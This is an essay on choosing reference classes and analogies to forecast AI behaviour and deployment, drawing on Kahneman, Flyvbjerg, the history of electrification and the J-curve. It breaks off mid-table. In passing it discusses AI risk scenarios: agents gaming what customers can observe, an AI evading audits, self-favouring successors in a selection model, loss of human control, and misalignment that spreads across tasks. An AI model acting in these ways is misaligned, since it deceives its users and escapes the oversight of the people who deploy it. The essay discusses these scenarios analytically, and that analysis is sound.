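# Reference classes for forecasting how advanced AI will behave and be deployed

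## What a reference class is and why the choice matters for AI

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that a forecaster can use their outcomes to predict the new one. An insurer uses one when it prices a young driver's policy from the accident records of other young drivers. The base rate of an outcome is the share of cases in the class where it occurred. If 40 of 100 comparable projects failed, the base rate of failure is 40%.

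Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks that people do, has no comparable set of earlier cases, so forecasters have compared it to stock markets, government departments, electricity and the arrival of new species, among other things. These comparisons lead to very different expectations. People who think of electricity tend to expect AGI to spread gradually as factories and offices reorganise around it, while those who think of a new species tend to worry because of what happened to the animals that were already there. The usefulness of a comparison also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. One that helps predict what AI systems will do may not help predict where and how fast people will use them, and vice versa.

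### The curriculum committee

The standard illustration of the method comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the textbook. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and centred on two.

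Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how the present team compared, he said it was below average, but not by much. The team carried on anyway. The book took another eight years, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

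Fox first took what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case itself. He considered the chapters already written and the pace so far, and added a few months' margin for error. When he gave his second, very different answer to the same question, he took the outside view, forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases. He had already known about the other teams but had not connected them with his own. The inside view failed partly because the early chapters were the easy ones, and partly because nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that slowed the work. Other teams had presumably met similar troubles, so their completion times already included the delay without anyone having to predict its cause.

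Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second forecast a fluke and admits that a tally from memory falls short of scientific standards. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the inside view may be far from it.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets the method out as a procedure for large building projects:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
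2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project within the distribution.

For the committee, the reference class was teams writing a curriculum from scratch. Such teams had a 40% chance of never finishing, and the rest took seven to ten years. The committee's team ranked slightly below the middle of the class. A forecast made this way is a starting point, to be adjusted for what is known about the particular case. For example, someone guessing a woman's height, knowing only that she lives in New York, should guess the average for women in the city, and should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

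British transport officials adopted the procedure in 2004 to correct for planners' optimism and the incentives of people who want projects approved. Flyvbjerg concedes two limits that matter for AI: a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and a forecast from precedent can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. People who forecast AI disagree about whether the outside view is still worth much under those conditions.

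### One case, many classes

Step one is difficult because any single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule fixes which class to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, in 1949. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with a man who wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He is a 40-year-old American and a heavy smoker, and the 15-year survival rate for 40-year-old American men differs from the rate for heavy smokers.

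The choice of reference class can also change the cost forecast for a construction project. Flyvbjerg reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels. Suppose a city plans a railway tunnel that its engineers expect to cost 1 billion euros. The tunnel belongs to both classes, so the city could reasonably forecast a cost of about 1.45 billion euros from the rail average or about 1.34 billion from the average for bridges and tunnels.

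Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whose 2007 account Buchholz draws on, objected that "reliable" is vague and that not all classes can be ranked by narrowness. For example, men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. Hájek also argued that every common interpretation of probability, not just the frequency interpretation, faces some version of the reference class problem.

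Each condition added to a class also leaves fewer cases to learn from. In one American drug case, a court used a class with only one member. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier trips. To sentence him, the court needed the total for all eight. It first multiplied the known amount by eight, but that judgment was overturned. Analysts then used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. Critics asked why they had chosen that class rather than all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, so in principle he belonged to that class as well.

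The philosopher Wesley Salmon offered a way to discard classes like that last one. A property C belongs in the definition of the class only if it changes the probability of the outcome, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). Smoking passes this test for survival, and the colour of Smith's front door presumably fails it. The test works well when there are enough cases to measure the difference. There are too few for AI, and much of the disagreement is about whether properties such as pursuing goals, being sold by companies, or running as thousands of interacting copies change the outcome.

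*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that people construct with models, and denies that the reference class problem is a problem. Suppose a forecaster assigns the same probability p to each of n cases and requires the forecasts to add up to the number of events that occurred. If yᵢ is 1 when the event occurs in case i and 0 when it does not, then np = Σyᵢ, so p = (1/n)Σyᵢ, the frequency in the group. A different grouping can give a different p, and on this view the two need not be rival measurements of one hidden quantity. That may well resolve the philosophical puzzle, but the city with the tunnel still has to choose one figure for its budget.

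### Frequencies, mechanisms and warnings

Many of the comparisons people draw with AI are analogies rather than reference classes, because they supply no frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy: S resembles T in certain known respects; S has some further feature; therefore T has that feature too, or one like it. Such an argument needs only one earlier case, and people often use it only to persuade others to take an idea seriously.

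Analogies vary widely in strength. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that they turn on their axes, and he concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The compound's chemical structure also resembled morphine's, so he guessed that it would relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. Neither man had a base rate, but Schaumann had reason to think the drug's chemistry connected the features he saw with pain relief, while Reid had little reason to connect moons with life. We can learn a lot from a single case when there is a mechanism of that sort.

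Researchers who study how governments might control AI often compare it to nuclear weapons because of the scale of the possible harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and finds that the comparison is useful even where the two differ, because explaining why a nuclear policy would not suit AI offers a cautionary lesson. It also finds that old proposals for radical international control widen the range of options people are willing to discuss. The review notes one weakness of the comparison, that there has been only one nuclear age. One case is not enough to estimate how often attempts to control a dangerous technology succeed.

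People often blur the distinction between a reference class and an analogy. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the resemblance loose. His example is the choice between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species. He guessed that only about a fifth of the appeals to the "outside view" he came across involved a reference class, and that the rest used the term's good reputation to support intuition, deference to experts or a dislike of strange conclusions. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, recommends averaging three to five similar historical examples as a baseline, which is more than an analogy but much less than the distribution Flyvbjerg asks for. Some evidence favours gathering more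 cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's *Robust analogizing and the outside view* found, in a study of private-equity investments, that a class of analogies did better than a few that the investor knew well.

### Behaviour and deployment

A forecast about AI can have either of two subjects. A behaviour forecast concerns what AI systems will do, including whether they act as their developers and users intend. For example, if a company lets a language-model agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task) handle purchasing, a behaviour forecast could cover whether the agent will stay within its spending limits when breaking them would get the job done sooner.

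A deployment forecast is about where, how fast and in what form people will use AI, and with what economic effect. For example, it might estimate the share of manufacturers that will let agents do their purchasing in 2030. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users once it is available, and the adoption lag is the time between its invention and its use in a given place or industry. Economists studying the effect on growth often look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

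The outcomes in a reference class have to match the question. The dates when factories installed electric motors can help forecast when companies will deploy AI, while records of employees who broke their firms' spending rules can help forecast how AI will behave. Neither set of records covers the other question. Capability is a third question, since an agent able to handle a company's purchasing might do it dishonestly, or might go unused because the company's lawyers objected.

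*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a related distinction between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people having different definitions and targets in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is three years old, and wording probably explains some of the gap, since the report estimates that framing alone shifts answers by ten to fifteen years. Subtracting that still leaves more than half a century between two events that a casual reader might think are the same.

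### The candidates

Six comparisons recur in the literature on AI. Richard Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), written for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares AI with markets, which reduce a complicated world to prices and process them on a scale no person could. Bureaucracies and firms do the same with forms and files. They also have long experience of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests.

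A broader class is complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that adjust to one another, so the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Séb Krier's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025) describes AGI as many models and products working alongside existing markets and bureaucracies. Others start from general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving and which lead to further inventions. The usual example is electricity, and the Berkman Klein Center's *ai normal technology* (2025) attributes the comparison between AI and electricity to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

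Comparing advanced AI to a new species draws on what happened to other animals, and to the land and food they depended on, when a more capable species such as humans appeared. Earlier AI systems are the reference class most similar to the systems forecasters want to predict, but they are weaker and their history is short.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to quantify several of these classes, along with past inventions and product recalls. He knew the standard complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes its preferred class until everyone is back to arguing from intuition. His own results show why people complain, since his estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 differed more than a thousandfold depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He still thought the exercise worthwhile,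 because some classes are more plausible than others and because it shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on.

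## The argument that AI resembles markets, bureaucracies and other complex systems

Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks the usual comparison between machine intelligence and a human mind overlooks what AI shares with markets and bureaucracies. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, converts text and images into numbers, much as markets rely on prices and bureaucracies on forms. All three leave out most of the detail, which lets them handle so much material so quickly.

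Danzig also argues that AI, markets and bureaucracies all find patterns without working out causes. Someone can forecast rain from a falling barometer without knowing why the two go together. Similarly, traders can arrive at a price for wheat without any of them knowing everything that moved it, and a junior official can apply a rule without judging whether it makes sense in the case at hand. Danzig limits this claim to the lower levels of a bureaucracy, because senior officials can add their own judgment. If he is right, some complaints about AI, such as its lack of common sense, are old complaints about bureaucracies. For example, a benefits office may turn away a deserving applicant because the form has no box for her situation.

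Markets are also opaque. Newspapers give conflicting explanations each morning for the previous day's share prices, yet people keep trading. Danzig concludes that how much opacity we accept depends on our role. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without understanding it. An officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has labelled hostile needs to know where the machine tends to go wrong, and a regulator needs to know even more. People whom a system assesses, such as applicants for a driving licence, care less about how it works than about whether it has misjudged them.

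Markets, bureaucracies and AI systems all depend on data but get it in different ways. Governments can order people to file tax returns. Markets reward people for acting on what they know, and each bid or offer reveals some of it. The builders of AI systems have mostly taken data that others collected, or simulated their own. Danzig thinks this should temper fears of a superintelligent machine taking over, since even a very intelligent system would need information about weapons to use them and about people to manipulate them. He expects this constraint to loosen as sensors and simulations supply more data.

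He expects people to stop finding AI unnatural, as they did with markets and bureaucracies. He also expects regulation to follow disasters, as the Securities and Exchange Commission followed the crash of 1929 and new financial rules followed the crisis of 2008. He recommends supervising AI systems the way organisations supervise junior staff, with probation, audits and gradual promotion, because a test before deployment cannot show how a system will act in situations that nobody foresaw. He worries that AI is spreading much faster than markets and bureaucracies, which societies had centuries to learn to control.

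Danzig chose his examples for their usefulness and did not try to make them representative. He does not count the crashes that led to no new rules, so his history offers a plausible mechanism for regulation but no base rate. Part of his comparison is also out of date. In 2022 he wrote that only humans have insight into causes and that AI systems almost entirely lacked the ability to form concepts. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would remain too hard for AI for several years. Models have become far more capable since then, and it is hard to describe their work as only pattern matching.

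### Many systems shaped by demand

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, takes up Danzig's comparison and adds the role of customers. He says that companies build what someone will pay for at a cost the companies can bear, and complains that people discuss AGI as if these constraints didn't exist. He therefore expects many models and products instead of a single system. He thinks safety researchers should look at incentives instead of looking for human-like intentions in AI. He also thinks it would be a mistake to have one regulator for AI, since no single regulator covers "the economy" either, but he still wants companies to test their models.

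Krier credits much of this to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services". In the slides for his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argues that AI systems perform tasks, and that the research and development that produces them is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece. This speeds up the creation of further AI systems until some service exists for almost any task, including building new services. Together, these services would be as capable as AGI, though no single system would need to be. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he called agents useful products of this process but denied that they were central to it.

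Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translation system needs to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when the text is finished, and it gains nothing from seizing more computers. Drexler argues that very capable systems can have goals with similar limits on time and resources. Customers could also ask several systems for competing proposals and have others look for flaws. He does not think this makes AI safe, and he lists among the risks that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

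In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revisited the forecast four years later, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the broader picture was still right, because companies were adapting these general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions. But he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw little value in them. He also noted that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous one.

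Demand helps to explain which products companies sell, but it is a weaker guide to how those products behave, because customers can only reward what they can observe. A manager who buys a research agent may want accurate reports but only have time to check that they look professional. Competition for that manager's money would then favour agents that produce professional-looking reports, whether or not the reports are accurate.

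### Language models as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make a similar comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that a language model lets people use information that other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and printing did. Markets and bureaucracies are social technologies, which also help people coordinate.

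Like Danzig, Farrell and colleagues emphasise what a summary leaves out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few economic variables that looked stable and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building. Language models are trained to reproduce the patterns in their training text as well as possible on average, so Farrell and colleagues expect them to do best in common situations and worst in rare or new ones. The researchers are less certain about the effect on society. Widespread use of the same few models might make everyone's writing and ideas more alike, or people might have different models debate each other and discover connections that no one had noticed.

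William Cullerne Bown objected that a market produces a single number and an election picks a winner, while a language model can do many different things. Farrell replied in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that bureaucracies create classification systems that people also use for many purposes. This seems a fair answer, although it also shows how loose the resemblance is.

Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) applies the idea to government. They argue against some enthusiasts' vision of a leader replacing officials with AI agents that carry out every order exactly, because much of an official's work consists of choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the Second World War, for example, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to respond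 to a system that monitors them. Chinese leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders relied on reports written by a language model, officials could manipulate the documents it read. Farrell and Shalizi decline to make general predictions, but they offer a "hesitant bet" that AI-assisted bureaucracies will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope.

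The table sets out what each of these views implies for the two kinds of forecast, and what evidence would count against it.

| View | Behaviour | Deployment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Errors where the data omit context; reasons that are hard to trace | Markets absorb AI faster than bureaucracies do; regulation follows disasters | AI that handles odd cases as well as ordinary ones; serious accidents that lead to no new rules |
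| Krier | Systems respond to commercial incentives | Many models and products, which differ by sector | Systems that persistently pursue aims nobody pays for; one system that displaces the rest |
| Drexler | Bounded tasks, with little reason to pursue long-term aims | Services spread to nearly every task; agents are one product among many | Customers who get much more value from a single general agent than from a set of services |
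| Farrell and colleagues | Recombination of what people have written, weakest on anything new | Large effects on culture and power, depending on institutions | Models that regularly make discoveries or form goals of their own |

Some of that evidence is now available. Progress in mathematics counts against the expectation that models will be weak on anything new. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues argued that language models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. Language-model agents make that position harder to maintain, although Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an agent. AI can also be described both as a social technology and in terms of agents, since a bureaucracy is a social technology and contains many agents.

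### What complex systems have in common

Markets and bureaucracies are complex adaptive systems, as are insect colonies, cities and social networks. Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, argue that AI is one too because it shares several features with the others.

One shared feature is feedback. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers offer, and those offers then inform its next predictions. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes text written by earlier models, so errors can build up from one generation to the next. Another shared feature is emergence, or behaviour that the parts alone do not reveal. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but which abilities it will gain is much harder to foresee. GPT-3, which was larger than earlier models but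 similar in design, could learn a new task from a few examples.

Complex systems are also prone to rare, large failures that spread from one part to another. A power cut can take down an internet connection that the power company relies on, causing further power cuts. AI may be especially vulnerable because companies build many products on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can turn up in every product built on it. Flaws can also spread between tasks. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

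Complex systems are a difficult reference class to forecast from because almost any outcome would fit. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes complex adaptive systems as ones where a small disturbance may set off a chain of changes and a large intervention may have hardly any effect. A financial crisis caused by a new AI system would fit that description, and so would a market that adjusted to the system within a week. Kolt and colleagues themselves think it will probably be impossible to forecast in detail what happens when AI systems evaluate other AI systems. The class also has no useful base rate, because ant colonies, stock exchanges and its other members are too different for their failures to be averaged meaningfully.

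The comparison with complex systems gives some help in predicting the pattern of AI failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals will have a serious fault each year. If all the hospitals use the same model and the fault lies in the model, the average is still ten a year, but in most years there are no faults and about once a century all 1,000 systems fail together. There is then about a 90% chance that ten years of records would show no failures. Someone who used those records as a reference class would conclude that the system was very safe.

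Kolt and colleagues also make the testable claim that failures spread further when AI systems have more connections to other systems. This would help forecast which deployments carry the most risk, but not how often they will go wrong. They compare AI policy to pandemic policy, where border closures work best early, before anyone knows much about the disease. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by what is "reasonably foreseeable", because the worst failures of a complex system may be ones that nobody foresaw.

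### Employers, agents and trust

Economists have a more precise account of one part of this class, the relationship between a principal and the agent who acts for them. The economist Robin Hanson used it in a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, to question a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as reported profits or customer ratings, until people can no longer steer events. Hanson treated this as a principal-agent problem and asked how bad economists had found such problems to be.

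Economists who study princip
-agent problems measure part of the cost of delegation as agency rent, the extra benefit an agent gets because the principal cannot see everything. If a manager would take a job for 120,000 dollars a year but extracts 150,000 because the owners cannot tell how hard the work is, the rent is 30,000. Hanson saw little in this research to suggest that rents become enormous as agents become more capable. He asked readers to imagine a rich child choosing people to manage an estate. It is not obvious that the child does worse when the candidates are cleverer. A clever steward may be better at cheating, but also runs the estate better and has to compete with other clever stewards.

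In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that Christiano's scenario does not require huge agency rents. Each owner might get good value from each AI system while society gradually lost control, and a model of one principal and one agent leaves that loss out. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worry that an AI system could do something catastrophic that its owners never imagined. Economists have few models of principals who are unaware of what an agent could do, and Carlier and Davidson doubted that such models could teach us much about this case.

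They also found more general limits. Economists rarely study agents who are much more capable than their principals, and small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results. Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that agents work because someone pays them. These assumptions roughly fit an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The company can cap the agent's budget, audit some of its purchases and switch to another vendor's agent, and economists have studied similar remedies for human employees. The assumptions would fail for a system that could evade audits and ignore the courts. Hanson's argument therefore gives some reassurance about agents that companies can still check and replace, but much less about a system like that.

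### How far AI resembles a corporation

A similar dispute concerns corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things that no individual could, and people have lived with them for centuries. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that their abilities are superhuman only for certain kinds of work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. A large company that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than to pick its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

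Corporations also consist of people, who understand roughly what their colleagues are doing and can refuse to take part or tell a journalist. A company can't copy its best employee, and its decisions take as long as the meetings and emails behind them. Software doesn't have these limits. A company that trains one good AI purchasing agent can run 1,000 copies the same afternoon and keep them running around the clock. The copies would also share any weakness, as in the hospital example, whereas 1,000 human buyers would make different mistakes.

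Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, applied the standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The argument is roughly that people will build very capable systems that pursue goals, that nobody knows how to give them goals that match human values, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals will bring about a terrible future. Corporations also pursue goals and outperform individuals, and profit is not the same as human welfare. By the same reasoning, corporations would destroy almost everything people value. Corporations do real harm, but few people expect harm on that scale, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

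She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, or are not intelligent enough, or pursue their goals too inconsistently to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument for catastrophe should then include these points and show that AI will be different. Yudkowsky tries to do this, so their positions are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about how much each difference matters. If corporations behave tolerably because their employees have consciences, replacing the employees with AI could remove that safeguard, but if the main reasons are competition, customers and the law, the safeguards might carry over to AI.

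### A model in which competition fails

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses a model to examine the effect of competition on its own. In the model, firms use machines and electricity to produce goods for people and new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, and a machine lasts for one round of production, so each needs to make one replacement. Each machine's software contains a number, h, which determines how many new machines it makes before it makes anything for people. Every new machine gets a copy of that software.

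The efficient value of h is 1. If a machine has enough electricity to produce three units of output, it makes one replacement and two units of goods. Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.01, which make slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods. People still control the electricity and can leave any machine unplugged, but they cannot edit its software. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices will stop the faulty machines from taking over, and the answer depends on what buyers can see.

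If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can keep the fault from spreading. Machines with h above 1 can have a price of zero, so a firm that owns one earns nothing from the extra machines it produces. The firm therefore gives the machine only enough electricity to make one copy at most.

If buyers cannot see the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty machines make 1.01 copies each while the normal ones make one, so the faulty machines' share of the population grows. In the only stable outcome, machines produce nothing but machines, and people get no goods. So many machines share the electricity supply that each can only just replace itself.

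The surprising case is the one in between. Buyers now see a measurement of how many machines each machine made, with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so a measurement above 1 + a proves that something is wrong. Suppose the market destroys all the copies whenever this happens, which is the harshest treatment possible. A faulty machine then leaves on average

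h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1 this equals 1. Its slope there is G(a) − g(a), where g is the density of the error, or how likely errors are around a given size. G(a) is 1 because no error exceeds *a*. Ely and Szentes assume that the density changes smoothly, so it falls to zero at the largest possible error. The slope is therefore 1, and a machine with h slightly above 1 leaves more than one surviving copy on average. They prove that the efficient outcome is unstable however small *a* is, and that the only stable outcome is again the one where people get nothing.

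A numerical example shows how competition removes obvious faults but lets slight ones through. Suppose the largest error is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. The market catches a machine with h = 1.01 only when the error exceeds 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. Such a machine leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, surviving copies, so after 1,000 generations its descendants have multiplied about 140 times. The market catches a machine with h = 1.05 about 12.5% of the time, so it leaves only 0.92 copies and its line dies out.

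The fault's spread depends on the smoothness assumption. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the market would catch the machine with h = 1.01 about 5% of the time. The machine would then leave 0.96 copies on average, and the fault would disappear. The model also assumes that buyers believe every machine in the normal range is normal, so they treat a measurement of 1.09 the same as one of 1.00. Real buyers who knew about the fault would probably pay less for machines with high measurements, which would slow its spread.

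The larger difference between Ely and Szentes's model and current AI is in how copies arise. An AI company keeps a master copy of each AI system, knows which version each customer is using, and can average the results of millions of uses to find a very small bias. Nobody in Ely and Szentes's model can do this, because the faulty machines look like all the others. Their model also has no regulators or lawsuits. It becomes more relevant as companies use AI to train and test its successors, which Ely and Szentes mention as a current example of machines making machines. If each generation of AI slightly favoured successors like itself, customers comparing finished products might never notice. Krier's confidence that demand will shape AI depends on customers being able to detect such differences, or on someone else checking for them.

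## The argument that AI will spread like electricity and computers

Customers have to rearrange their work to make use of whatever AI companies sell. Forecasters who expect this to take decades usually point to earlier general-purpose technologies, and most often to the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used that history in 1990 to explain why computers had raised productivity so little, and people have since applied the comparison to AI.

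### How factories took up electricity

The first central power station in the United States opened at Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882. Seventeen years later, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Mowery and Rosenberg's *Electric Power* (2012). Steam engines supplied about 80%. Electricity's share passed 50% around 1919 and came close to 80% in 1929. By Devine's (1983) count, that was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

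In a typical steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept the shafts. Under this "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shafting that ran a group of machines. "Unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor, became common only in the 1920s. Without shafts to hold up, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest.

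David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, blame the delay mainly on the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies brought the price down. Architects, engineers and managers also had to work out the new designs one building at a time, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's 1990 paper. Growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery changed over fastest because they were building new plants anyway.

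The gains were large when they came. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. But the labour market also changed in those years. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly industrial wage, relative to other prices, rose to 50 to 70% above its level a decade earlier. This gave employers good reasons to save labour and to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think electrification and these labour market changes together produced the surge, so a forecaster who expects AI to repeat it is also assuming that similarly favourable conditions will coincide with AI's spread. Evidence from individual factories is scarce because, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025)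 notes, the manuscript records of the manufacturing census no longer exist.

Steam took even longer to have an effect. It raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt began selling engines, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that an IMF article (2025) summarises. Economists disagree about how many other technologies belong in the class. One well-known list includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers and the factory system, but David and Wright suspect that history has been too short for so many revolutions. Economists also put a technology on the list after it has changed the economy, so the list can suggest how long successful technologies take to do this, but not how often promising technologies fail to do so.

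### Computers, the J-curve and adoption lags

Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995 and stayed high for about a decade.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation, but statisticians mostly don't count these as investments. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls with it, even though the ten are building something valuable. When the redesign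 is finished, all 100 go back to production and make 120 units a day. Output has risen by a third from 90, and so has measured productivity, but the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started. Official figures therefore understate progress at first and overstate it later, which looks like a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after correcting for the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

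The J-curve makes it hard to judge AI by its early effect on productivity, because companies that are reorganising successfully and companies that are wasting their money would both show disappointing figures for some years.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) uses a much larger sample, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies range from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This lag shrank by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

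Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average lag is the closest thing to a proper base rate in this comparison, but it only measures the time until a country starts using a technology, which may be long before most people there use it much. AI companies can release a chatbot in most of the world on the same day, so that lag has almost disappeared for AI. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how heavily they used them. The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast of when AI will reach a country, and little help in predicting how long people there will then take to use it well.

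### AI as a normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades, and they think people can keep control of it as they do with other tools.

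Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a July 2025 World Bank conference use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Better language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas; the need to learn from real use | Benchmarks |
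| Product development | AI code editors | Models that can do a task but not reliably | Trials of work with and without the product |
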